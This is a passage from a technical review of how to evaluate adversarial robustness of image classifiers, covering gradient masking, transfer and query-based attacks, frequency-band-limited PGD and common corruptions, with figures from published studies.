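Tramèr and colleagues argue that such attacks cannot be automated. Talluri summarises a 2025 benchmark that tested this claim with language-model agents. The best agent broke 75% of simplified defences written as exercises but only 13% of real research implementations, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Results from models of that time are a poor guide to what current models can do.

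### A defence that partly survived

Although many defences have been broken, not every surprising result is masking. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides a modest counterexample. It studies defences that compress and reconstruct ImageNet images before classifying them. Some learned compressors aim for realism, meaning they fill in plausible texture where compression has removed detail. One compressor, CRDR, can vary realism within a single network.

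Gradient masking can make a model look robust when the attack has failed. In one experiment, a classifier with a compressor called Hyperprior in front of it had 78.9% accuracy under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, almost the same as on clean images. Accuracy was 79.2% when random numbers replaced the compressor's gradients, so the real gradients had not helped the attack. BPDA, which used the gradients of a second network trained to imitate the compressor, reduced accuracy to 1.0% in ten steps.

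For CRDR in the high-realism setting, by contrast, ten-step attacks at 4/255 left 35.9% accuracy when they used the model's own gradients and 47.6% when they used the imitation network's. If a model is not masking its gradients, attacks that use them should be the stronger ones. Accuracy also fell to 1.3% under a long attack at 16/255, as the large-budget check requires. The table shows how accuracy in the two settings changed at 4/255 as the attack grew longer.

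| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Extra attack steps removed nearly half of the apparent robustness, but the last doubling of the steps removed less than a percentage point, and the high-realism setting kept its advantage. At 8/255, that setting retained 6.5% after 400 steps and was still losing about a percentage point per doubling. The loss surface was almost equally rough in both settings, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

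Some real robustness probably remains at 4/255, although 19.2% is only an upper bound. Nearly all the attacks used cross-entropy, and another loss might lower that figure. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input and also produces realistic images, is a discouraging precedent. Talluri describes how its robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. CRDR also helped only ordinary classifiers. When Räber and colleagues placed it in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

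## What do attacks without access to the gradients add?

White-box attacks follow the target model's own gradients, so they fail when those gradients are misleading. Transfer attacks avoid this problem by taking gradients from another model, and query-based attacks avoid it by using only the target's outputs. Either may succeed on images where a white-box attack failed. But both have their own weaknesses, which can make a regularised model look robust when it isn't.

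### How a transfer attack works

1. Choose a surrogate, which can be any classifier with the same classes.
2. Run a gradient attack on the surrogate for every test image, within the perturbation budget.
3. Save the perturbed images, rounded to whole pixel levels.
4. Classify the saved images with each target model and count the correct answers.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) recommend saving the images in a standard format such as PNG or JPEG, because several studies had tested images with unrounded pixel values that no image file could store. PNG is the safer choice, since JPEG compression changes the pixels again and may push an image outside the budget.

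A transfer attack can model an outsider who has no access to the target, or it can test for gradient masking. These purposes call for different surrogates. An outsider would know little about the target's training, and *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual evaluations make an assumption that violates this condition. A test for masking doesn't need to be realistic, so the evaluator should use whatever surrogates produce attacks that fool the target on the most images, including surrogates trained on the target's own data with its own regulariser.

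To detect gradient masking, the evaluator should compare attacks image by image, because the totals may not reveal it. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 600 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack breaks 300, including 40 that the white-box attack failed to break. The white-box attack then missed at least 40 adversarial examples, and robust accuracy is at most 36%, not 40%.

### The size and alignment of gradients

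A single-step ℓ∞ attack on the surrogate produces the perturbation ε·sign(∇L_surrogate). To first order, this raises the target's loss by

ε ∇L_target · sign(∇L_surrogate)

A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε‖∇L_target‖₁. The transferred perturbation therefore achieves only a fraction of the direct effect:

alignment = ∇L_target · sign(∇L_surrogate) / ‖∇L_target‖₁

The alignment is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel value, and 0 if agreements and disagreements cancel out. It can also be negative, and the perturbation then lowers the target's loss. A transfer attack can thus fail because the target's gradient is small, which may be real robustness, or because the two gradients are poorly aligned, which doesn't make the target robust.

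Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same result for ℓ2 perturbations, where the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In their experiments, this cosine correlated with how close a transfer attack came to matching a direct attack's success.

An invented example with three pixel values shows how alignment can mislead. The baseline's gradient is (3, −2, 1), model A's is (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) and model B's is (3, 2, −1). The signs of the baseline's gradient are (1, −1, 1), so the baseline's perturbation raises A's loss by (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)ε = 1.2ε and B's by (3 − 2 − 1)ε = 0. The table gives the rise in loss for every pair, with the direct attacks on the diagonal.

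| Surrogate | Baseline as target | A as target | B as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6ε | 1.2ε | 0 |
| A | 6ε | 1.2ε | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 6ε |

An evaluator who used only perturbations computed on the baseline would rank B first, even though a direct attack raises B's loss by 6ε, as much as it raises the baseline's. B's gradient is as large as the baseline's but points in a different direction, while A's is a fifth of the size.

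Adding A as a surrogate doesn't correct the ranking, because A's gradient has the same signs as the baseline's. Adding a second copy of B, trained with the same regulariser from another random seed, probably would correct it. If the copy's gradient were (2, 3, −1), its perturbation would have the signs (1, 1, −1) and would raise B's loss by the full 6ε.

The transfer ranking also depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attack moves along the gradient itself instead of its signs. For the same three models, the baseline's ℓ2 perturbation raises A's loss by 0.75ε and B's by 1.07ε, so the ranking is now correct.

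The formula relies on the target's gradient at the clean image, which may be misleading. A's gradient could be small because its loss is flat throughout the perturbation budget, or only because its logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient has almost vanished. Measuring A's loss on the transferred images helps to distinguish these cases. If the loss rises by much more than 1.2ε, the gradient at the clean image was a poor guide to the loss elsewhere within the budget.

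A surrogate with the same regulariser may mask its gradients as the target does, and the attack would then stall on the surrogate. The baseline is more likely to have usable gradients but may be poorly aligned with the target. An evaluator needs both kinds of surrogate, and might add one trained with the same regulariser at a lower strength α.

### A full matrix of surrogates and targets

The example is a reason to use every model in the comparison as both surrogate and target. With three training methods and two seeds for each, there are six models and 36 pairs. The evaluator runs only six gradient attacks, one on each model, and saves the resulting images. For each of the other 30 pairs, the target classifies each saved image once, which takes little compute.

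For each target, an image counts as broken if a perturbation from any surrogate fools the model. Averaging over surrogates would make a model look more robust if it is poorly aligned with most of them. Every target, including the baseline, should have a surrogate trained in the same way from another seed, because targets with such a surrogate face a harder test than those without one.

Differences between rows of the matrix show how good the surrogates are, which depends heavily on regularisation. Demontis and colleagues trained several types of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. The strongly regularised versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool as targets, but they were also better surrogates. Their perturbations transferred better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on a fifth of the data. Demontis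 and colleagues attribute this to smoother and more stable loss surfaces. On an irregular surface, an attack tends to stop at a local peak that other models don't share.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured the effect for several regularisers on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on each surrogate and applied the perturbations to an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The table gives the success rate, averaged over three seeds. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

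| Surrogate's training | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| Label smoothing, lower setting | 33.4% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial training | 59.0% | 87.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 62.3% | 96.0% |
| Jacobian penalty | 74.2% | 94.1% |
| SAM | 76.1% | 97.5% |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 83.1% | 98.6% |

The target's training was the same throughout, so the surrogate accounts for the range from 47.5% to 98.6% at 8/255. Comparing two models by swapping their perturbations is therefore risky. If a gradient-penalised model's perturbations fool the baseline more often than the baseline's fool the penalised model, the penalised model may be more robust, or it may just be the better surrogate.

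Zhang and colleagues explain the results by the surrogate's smoothness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and by how similar its gradients are to the target's. Adversarial training with a small budget makes a model much smoother and reduces similarity only slightly. With larger budgets, smoothness hardly improves further while similarity keeps falling, so transfer success first rises with the training budget and then declines. Label smoothing also made the surrogates smoother, but it reduced similarity enough to make them worse overall. Strong regularisation therefore doesn't guarantee a good surrogate, which qualifies the advice of Demontis and colleagues to prefer strongly regularised ones.

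### Which attack to run on the surrogate

FGSM is a poor choice because it often fails even on the surrogate. Taking more steps fixes this but can make the attack transfer less well. Wang and colleagues compared over a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows the success rates of five of these attacks, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets are another convolutional network (VGG-16), a vision transformer (ViT) and an adversarially trained model.

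| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Iterative FGSM is PGD without the random start. It fooled the surrogate on almost every image, but transferred less well than the single-step version because it had adapted to details peculiar to the surrogate. Momentum counteracts this by accumulating the gradients from earlier steps:

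v ← μv + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁

The attack then moves each pixel value in the direction of the sign of v, so directions that persist over many steps outweigh those that appear once. Random resizing has a similar purpose. Computing each gradient on a resized and padded copy of the image favours perturbations that don't depend on the exact position of each pixel. OPS, the strongest attack in the table, combines many such transformations with random perturbations.

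The surrogate column is needed to interpret the others. FGSM failed on half the images even on its own surrogate, so its failures on other models are weak evidence of those models' robustness. When iterative FGSM failed on the ViT, it had nearly always fooled the surrogate, so the perturbations had failed to transfer. The ViT classified 92.5% of the images perturbed by iterative FGSM correctly, but another attack in the benchmark, which used the ViT's own gradients, fooled it on 99.9%, so its apparent resistance had little to do with robustness.

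The adversarially trained model's results barely changed across the first four attacks. Some of its errors would probably have occurred without an attack, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a successful attack. The adversarially trained ImageNet models that Liu and colleagues tested misclassified 20% to 37% of clean images. Changing the surrogate had more effect than changing the attack. When Wang and colleagues used the momentum attack on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution, the success rate on the adversarially trained model rose from 40.6% to 70.8%. A regularised model that resists perturbations from an ordinary surrogate may therefore be much less resistant to those from a better one.

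An ensemble attack averages the losses, logits or probabilities of several surrogates and follows the gradient of the average, which favours perturbations that fool all of them. Wang and colleagues tried this with four convolutional networks. On the nine models and defences outside the ensemble, the momentum attack's average success rate was 27.7% with ResNet-50 alone and 52.2% with the ensemble. An evaluator should leave the target out of the ensemble, since the attack would otherwise use the target's own gradients.

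The attack should also use the whole perturbation budget. Demontis and colleagues point out that adversarial images transfer better when the surrogate misclassifies them with high confidence than when they only just cross its decision boundary. Attacks such as DeepFool, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the surrogate's prediction, are therefore poorly suited to transfer.

Finally, the attack should count any wrong label as a success, because targeted transfer is much harder. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, the attack with the highest average success reached the chosen class on 41.5% of images for the ViT but only 0.2% for the adversarially trained model. *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) improved targeted transfer by perturbing the low-frequency part of the image, but a low success rate in a targeted test is still weak evidence of robustness.

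### Do transfer attacks and white-box attacks rank models alike?

Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet models with higher white-box accuracy generally also resisted transferred perturbations better. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the largest Swin transformer had 62.3% accuracy, the largest ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) had 60.1%, and a ResNet-50 had 34.1%. Against perturbations transferred between these models at 8/255, Swin models again did best among the transformers and ConvNeXt models among the convolutional networks.

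This is reassuring, but most of these models were adversarially trained with the same norm and budget. Their gradients may therefore have been fairly well aligned, so that gradient size determined the ranking. Nothing ensures this alignment when the models use different regularisers, and model B in the example shows what can go wrong.

Architecture also affects alignment. Among ordinarily trained models, Liu and colleagues found that perturbations transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than within either family. If the regularised model and the baseline come from different families, a surrogate from one family gives the model from the other an advantage.

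The best transfer attack also depends on how the target was trained. Liu and colleagues tested five transfer attacks. Ordinarily trained models were generally most vulnerable to the attack that used random resizing, while adversarially trained models were most vulnerable to the plain momentum attack. They suggest that against adversarially trained models, an attack's strength on the surrogate matters as well as how well it transfers. An evaluator who used only random resizing would miss more vulnerable images on the adversarially trained models than on the ordinary ones, so the matrix should include at least these two attacks.

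### Three attacks that only query the model

Query-based attacks need no surrogate, so alignment is not a problem. They differ in which outputs they use.

Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label:

1. Start from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise.
2. Take a small random step that leaves the distance to the original image roughly unchanged, then a small step towards the original.
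3. Query the model, and keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.
4. Adjust the step sizes according to how often steps succeed, and repeat.

The result is an image just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and its distance from the original is an estimate of the minimum perturbation. If the search stops early, the estimate is too large.

SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed set, either single pixel values or wave patterns, and adds a small step in that direction. If the model's probability for the correct class falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction.

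Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes. Its ℓ∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes of ±ε to the image. It then picks a square region at random, sets the perturbation of each colour there to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the gap between the scores narrows. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Nearly every pixel value stays ε away from its original value throughout, so the attack doesn't waste queries on small changes.

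What can defeat an attack depends on which model output it uses. If a model's logits are so large that the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, SimBA cannot detect small improvements and rejects every step. Square Attack avoids this problem if it has access to the logits, and Boundary Attack avoids it because it needs only the label. Results for the same regulariser can also differ between attacks. Attias and colleagues found that their similarity regulariser improved results against Boundary Attack but not against SimBA.

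### Too few queries

A query-based attack with too few queries makes a model look more robust than it is, as does PGD with too few steps. Suppose, for example, that SimBA attacks an idealised model with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The model's loss is linear, and its gradient has the same magnitude at all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If SimBA changes T values by equal amounts, each can change by 0.5/√T, so the loss rises in proportion to T × 0.5/√T = 0.5√T. A direct attack changes all 3,072 values and raises the loss in proportion to 0.5√3072, so SimBA achieves √(T/3072) of the direct attack's increase. SimBA needs 1.5 queries per value on average, because the first sign it tries is wrong half the time.

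| Queries | Values changed | Share of the direct attack's effect | Direct attack with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 15% | ε = 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 47% | ε = 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 1,333 | 66% | ε = 0.33 |
| 4,608 | 3,072 | 100% | ε = 0.50 |

An evaluator who stops after 1,000 queries has in effect tested the model at less than half the stated budget. These figures are for the best step size at each number of queries. With a fixed step of 0.2, SimBA would use up the ℓ2 budget after six changes and achieve about 4% of the direct effect, however many queries remained. Real loss surfaces are curved, so a real attack would usually need more queries than this.

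The shortfall also differs between models. In Croce and Hein's tests, Chan's Jacobian-regularised network scored 18 points higher than an adversarially trained one after 5,000 queries of Square Attack. The full AutoAttack showed that these scores were too high by at least 71 points for the regularised network and 9 for the adversarially trained one.

As with gradient attacks, the evaluator should add queries until each model's robust accuracy stops falling. Black-box attacks not unusually use 100,000 queries per image, or 100 million forward passes for 1,000 images. Running them last, and only on images that no white-box or transfer attack has broken, therefore saves a great deal of computation.

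## How should a suite of frequency-based perturbations be built?

Although a norm budget allows any pattern of changes, Xie, He and Fang (2026) found in *TaFD* that norm-bounded attacks concentrate their energy at higher spatial frequencies, while an attack that shifts an image's colours works at low ones. On CIFAR-100, one defence kept 25.5% accuracy against Auto-PGD, which is norm-bounded, but 2.9% against the colour attack. Another kept 4.7% against Auto-PGD and 30.3% against the colour attack. Testing with norm-bounded attacks alone may therefore miss weaknesses at low frequencies, which is a reason to perturb each frequency range separately.

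### From pixels to waves

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites an image of M × N pixels as a sum of waves:

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

The complex number F(u, v) gives the strength and position of the wave that completes u cycles down the image and v cycles across it. An inverse transform recovers the image exactly. Because pixel values are real numbers, F(u, v) and F(−u, −v) describe the same wave, so the 1,024 coefficients of one 32 × 32 colour channel describe 514 distinct waves.

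The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses only cosine waves and gives real coefficients, which makes it easier to follow by hand. For a row of four values x₀ to x₃, it computes

c₀ = ½ Σₘ xₘ

cₖ = (1/√2) Σₘ xₘ cos(πk(2m + 1)/8) for k = 1, 2, 3

Suppose an attack with a budget of 8 levels changes four neighbouring pixels by (8, 8, 8, −8). Ordered from the uniform change to the fastest alternation, the coefficients are 8, 10.45, −8 and 4.33. Their squares add up to 256, as do the squares of the four pixel changes, so we can divide a perturbation's energy, the square of its ℓ2 norm, among the frequencies. Here the two slower waves hold 68% of the energy and the two faster ones 32%.

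A low-pass filter sets the last two coefficients to zero. Transforming back gives (10.83, 6.83, 1.17, −2.83), a smooth slope whose first value now exceeds the budget.

The DFT and DCT number their frequencies differently. Along one direction, coefficient k corresponds to k cycles across the image in the DFT but k/2 cycles in the DCT, so "a cut-off at 8" could mean eight cycles or four.

### Single waves and the Fourier heat map

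Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested models with one wave at a time. They scaled the wave of frequency (i, j) to an ℓ2 norm of 1, multiplied it by a fixed size, and added it to each colour channel of the image with a random sign. A Fourier heat map shows the error rate at every frequency, usually with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

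On CIFAR-10, with waves of size 4, an ordinarily trained model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but somewhat increased them at the very lowest.

On one 32 × 32 channel, a wave of norm 4 peaks at about 45 levels, more than five times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8. The waves aren't fitted to the model's gradients, so a heat map shows how a model responds to a strong disturbance that isn't aimed at its weaknesses. Even so, on ImageNet some single waves of norm 24 cut accuracy below 10% and left the images recognisable. An evaluator can turn the heat map into a crude query-based attack by trying every wave on each image and counting the image as broken if the model misclassifies it under any wave.

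Evaluators who average a heat map over frequency bands should report error rates as well as percentage rises in error. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared the full network with networks that had 90% of their weights pruned. They computed the percentage rise in error at each frequency and averaged it over a low band, |i| + |j| ≤ 8, and a high band of all other frequencies. For one pruning method, the average rise was 9.45% in the low band and 3.80% in the high band. On this measure, a rise in error from 5% to 6% counts as 20%, while a rise from 50% to 51% counts as 2%. Models often make fewer errors at the lowest frequencies, which inflates the low-band figure.

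### Random noise is not an attack

Random band-limited noise mixes many waves. Yin and colleagues drew Gaussian noise for every pixel, filtered it, and rescaled the result to an ℓ2 norm of 8. When the filter kept only the lowest-frequency 3 × 3 block of DFT coefficients, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model had less than half the error rate of the two other models. The two other models did far better on high-frequency noise.

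Noise measures average-case behaviour, whereas an attack looks for the worst case. How far the two differ depends on the width of the band. Suppose the loss is linear, and let r be the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, k the number of independent coefficients in the band, and g_B the part of the gradient that lies in the band. Then

typical change in loss from noise ≈ r‖g_B‖₂ / √k

largest rise in loss from an attack = r‖g_B‖₂

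The attack is three times as effective as typical noise in the low-frequency band of 9 coefficients, and 32 times as effective in the high-frequency band of the other 1,015. Surviving high-frequency noise is therefore much weaker evidence that a model will withstand attacks than surviving low-frequency noise of the same size.

The number of coefficients also distorts comparisons between bands. If the gradient is equally strong at every coefficient, ‖g_B‖₂ grows in proportion to √k. Noise of equal size then has the same effect in both bands, but an attack is 10.6 times as effective in the larger one. An evaluator might conclude that the model is especially sensitive to high frequencies, when the high band merely has more coefficients.

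### Keeping PGD inside a band

To test the worst case within a band, an evaluator can combine PGD with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some coefficients and deletes the rest. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, define

FreqMask(δ) = IDCT(mask · DCT(δ))

where IDCT is the inverse transform. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss at x + FreqMask(δ) and applies the mask again after the last step. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, filter the perturbation after every step instead, and then clip it to the budget:

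δ ← clip(FreqMask(δ + η · sign(∇L)), −ε, ε)

Here FreqMask uses a Fourier mask, and η is the step size.

If an attack filters its gradient before taking the sign, its step can have energy outside the band. In the four-pixel example, the filtered row (10.83, 6.83, 1.17, −2.83) has the signs (+, +, +, −), so the attack would step along (8, 8, 8, −8), which has 32% of its energy outside the band. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for earlier frequency-based attacks that have the same problem. They pass the whole image through the mask when computing the gradient, take the sign, and don't filter the perturbation afterwards, so they favour a band but aren't confined to it.

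Clipping causes a smaller leak. Cutting the first value of the filtered row from 10.83 to 8 puts 2.2% of the remaining energy into the two faster waves. Multiplying the whole row by 8/10.83 instead gives (8, 5.04, 0.87, −2.09), which stays in the band but has about a fifth less energy than the clipped row. A better compromise is to alternate filtering and clipping until the perturbation almost satisfies both limits, then filter once more and rescale. Keeping pixel values between 0 and 255 creates the same problem, since a white pixel can't get any brighter. Evaluators should therefore report the share of the final perturbation's energy that lies in the intended band.

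Filtering a finished adversarial image, as Huang and colleagues did, is a different test, because the attack did not have to stay inside the band. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested convolutional networks with standard training on CIFAR-10, using a series of filters that let through progressively higher frequencies. Accuracy rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero, which shows which frequencies in an existing perturbation reduce accuracy.

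### Sorting common corruptions

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are standard sets of test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, each at five severities. Like random noise, they test average-case behaviour, because nobody optimises them against the model. To sort the corruptions by frequency, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and measured how much of the difference was high-frequency:

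high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

where C(x) is the corrupted image and H a high-pass filter. They averaged this share over all images and severities. An evaluator who wants low, medium and high groups can measure the share in three bands in the same way, and should fix the groups before looking at any model's results.

The table shows some of Yin and colleagues' accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities.

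| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise in training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.46% | 80.17% |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 83.08% | 68.81% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 82.92% | 80.95% |

Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency, and both alternatives to ordinary training did worse on them. A single average would hide this, and the choice of average can reverse a ranking. Adversarial training has higher average accuracy than ordinary training but also a higher mean corruption error (108 against 100). Mean corruption error divides a model's error on each corruption by the ordinary model's error on it, then averages the results. Brightness changes therefore count heavily, because the ordinary model gets only 5.07%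 of those images wrong and the adversarially trained one 12.95%.

Corruptions in the same group can still affect a model differently. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies and counts as high-frequency only by comparison with natural images, whose energy is mostly low-frequency. Blur mainly removes fine detail from the image. Compared with an ordinary model, a model that Yin and colleagues trained with a low-pass filter in front improved accuracy on glass blur from 56.77% to 87.70%, but on impulse noise only from 54.28% to 59.99%.

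A corruption's spectrum doesn't fully describe it. Yin and colleagues trained a model on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, but at the highest severity of the actual fog corruption, its accuracy was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for the ordinary model. Noise and corruption tests therefore can't replace each other. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses both, along with PGD, and covers all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions.

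### Making budgets comparable across bands

Perturbations with the same ℓ∞ budget can differ in energy, which is the squared ℓ2 norm. On a 32 × 32 grey image, a sinusoid that peaks at 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √(1024/2), or about 0.71. A pattern that changes every pixel by 8/255, up or down, has a norm of 8/255 × √1024, or about 1.00. Gaussian noise whose largest value is 8/255 typically has a norm of about 0.3. The perturbations in a heat map, a noise test and an unrestricted attack that all use 8/255 can therefore differ roughly tenfold in energy.

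Most sinusoids that peak at 8 levels have an ℓ2 norm of 0.71. A uniform tint and a single-pixel checkerboard are also single frequencies, but with the same peak they have a norm of 1.00, because they change every pixel by the full amount. Matching the ℓ2 norms therefore equalises the energy but not the largest change. When the checkerboard is scaled to a norm of 0.71, it peaks at 5.7 levels.

Perturbations with the same budget can also differ in visibility. Sharma and colleagues found that at 16/255, unrestricted perturbations of ImageNet images were hard to see, while low-frequency ones were fairly visible, although people could still recognise the objects. To make perturbations equally visible, an evaluator would have to lower the low-frequency budget or use a measure of perceived difference.

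Kouni and colleagues propose matching sets of allowed perturbations by volume. Their attack limits a weighted combination of wave-like patterns, so the allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, δᵀMδ ≤ ρ², where the matrix M sets the cost of each pattern. For an image of n values, this ellipsoid has about the same volume as the ℓ∞ budget ε when ρ = ηε, with

η = √(2n/(πe)) · (πn · det M)^(1/(2n))

If M is the identity matrix, the ellipsoid is an ordinary ℓ2 ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and η is about 26.9, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has the same volume as an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.84.

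With volumes matched in this way, perturbations from the new attack transferred between RobustBench models for ImageNet with an average success rate of 63.4%, against 30.9% for AutoAttack at 4/255. But matching volumes in 3,072 dimensions only weakly limits how far an attack can go in any one direction. Stretching an ellipsoid tenfold along nine low-frequency directions leaves its volume unchanged if the other 3,063 directions shrink by just 0.7%. The higher success rate may therefore come partly from larger perturbations in the directions that matter. Volume matching also can't compare strictly band-limited sets, because they are flat and have zero volume in the full space of images.

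Most of these difficulties concern comparisons between bands, such as the claim that a regulariser helps more at high frequencies than at low ones. Two models tested in the same band face the same set of perturbations, whichever norm the evaluator chooses. One way to compare bands is to find each model's median minimum perturbation in each band and divide the regularised model's median by the baseline's. Suppose the baseline's medians are 0.40 in the low band and 0.10 in the high band, and the regularised model's are 0.44 and 0.30. The ratios are 1.1 and 3.0, so the regulariser raised the median by 10% in the low band and tripled it in the high band. This method requires no decision about which budgets are equivalent, though a failed attack in either band would still distort that band's ratio.

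### Where to put the cut-offs

Sharma and colleagues gave every mask the same number of coefficients, which removes the distortion caused by unequal counts. For ImageNet images of 299 × 299 pixels, one version of their low mask keeps the 128 × 128 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients, 18.3% of the total. The high mask keeps the same number of the highest-frequency coefficients. The mid mask has equal numbers of coefficients below and above it, and a fourth mask chooses rows and columns at random. There are few low-frequency coefficients, so masks with equal counts cover frequency ranges of very different widths. The table gives the approximate ranges, measuring each wave's frequency in whichever of its two directions has more cycles.

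| Mask | Cycles across the image |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 64 |
| Mid | 96 to 115 |
| High | 135 to 150 |

The mid band begins almost two-thirds of the way up the frequency range, and none of these three masks covers 64 to 96 cycles. The low band includes many frequencies that other researchers would call medium.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, used octaves, each twice as wide as the one below, with everything under 3.5 cycles per image in one band. Octaves separate the low frequencies better, but each has about four times as many coefficients as the one below. Shao and colleagues also warn against dividing frequencies only into low and high. For eleven ways of training a network, they measured how the energy of PGD perturbations was distributed among the octaves. For the more robust networks, the share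 was larger below 3.5 cycles per image but smaller between 7 and 14, so a single low band would have mixed opposite trends.

A frequency cut-off chosen for one image size doesn't carry over to another. Eight cycles across a 32-pixel image have a wavelength of four pixels, halfway up the frequency range, but across a 224-pixel image they have a wavelength of 28 pixels, 7% of the way up. Expressing the cut-off as a share of the range keeps the wavelength in pixels constant but changes how much of an object each wave covers.

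A cut-off scaled to image width may still not separate the same behaviour on two datasets. Chen and colleagues scaled their filters this way, but caution that the best-performing filter can differ between datasets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the spectra of PGD perturbations and found that an ordinarily trained ImageNet model relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Evaluators should therefore state cut-offs in both cycles per image and cycles per pixel, and say whether they apply before or after resizing. A CIFAR-10 image smoothly enlarged to 224 pixels has almost no content above 16 cycles per image, so a perturbation at 100 cycles would test the model on detail that its normal inputs lack.

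### Low-frequency attacks on defended and undefended models

Sharma and colleagues tested their masks with the momentum version of iterative FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images. Untargeted attacks had a perturbation limit of 16/255 and took 1 or 10 steps, while targeted attacks had a limit of 32/255 and took 10 steps. The masks kept between 32 × 32 and 256 × 256 coefficients.

The six target models were an ordinarily trained network, an adversarially trained network, and four versions of the adversarially trained network that added preprocessing from the leading defences of a 2017 competition. The preprocessing steps were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations, and median smoothing.

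The low mask beat the mid, high and random masks throughout. The random mask kept as many coefficients as the low mask, so a smaller search space alone doesn't explain the low mask's advantage. Comparing the low-frequency attack with an unrestricted one gave more varied results.

| Attack | Low-frequency attack compared with unrestricted attack |
|---|---|
| White-box on the ordinary network | Weaker |
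| White-box on the adversarially trained network, any error, 1 step | Stronger |
| The same with 10 steps | No better, but close |
| White-box on the adversarially trained network, particular class | Stronger |
| Computed on the adversarially trained network, applied with preprocessing | Much stronger |
| Transfer from other models to defended models, any error | Much stronger |
| Transfer between ordinary networks | No better |

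The adversarially trained network and the preprocessing defences were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the ordinary network. The denoiser, which had won the competition, gave no protection against them, even though the attack was not tailored to it.

The unrestricted attack could also have used any low-frequency perturbation within the budget, so when the restricted white-box attack succeeded more often, the unrestricted one must have missed adversarial examples. Band-limited PGD is therefore a useful check on ordinary PGD as well as a test of frequency sensitivity.

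The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model with 10-step PGD at 8/255, keeping only the perturbation's lowest-frequency coefficients. The last two columns give the success of perturbations transferred from another model of the same architecture.

| Coefficients kept | White-box | From an adversarially trained model | From an ordinary model |
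|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
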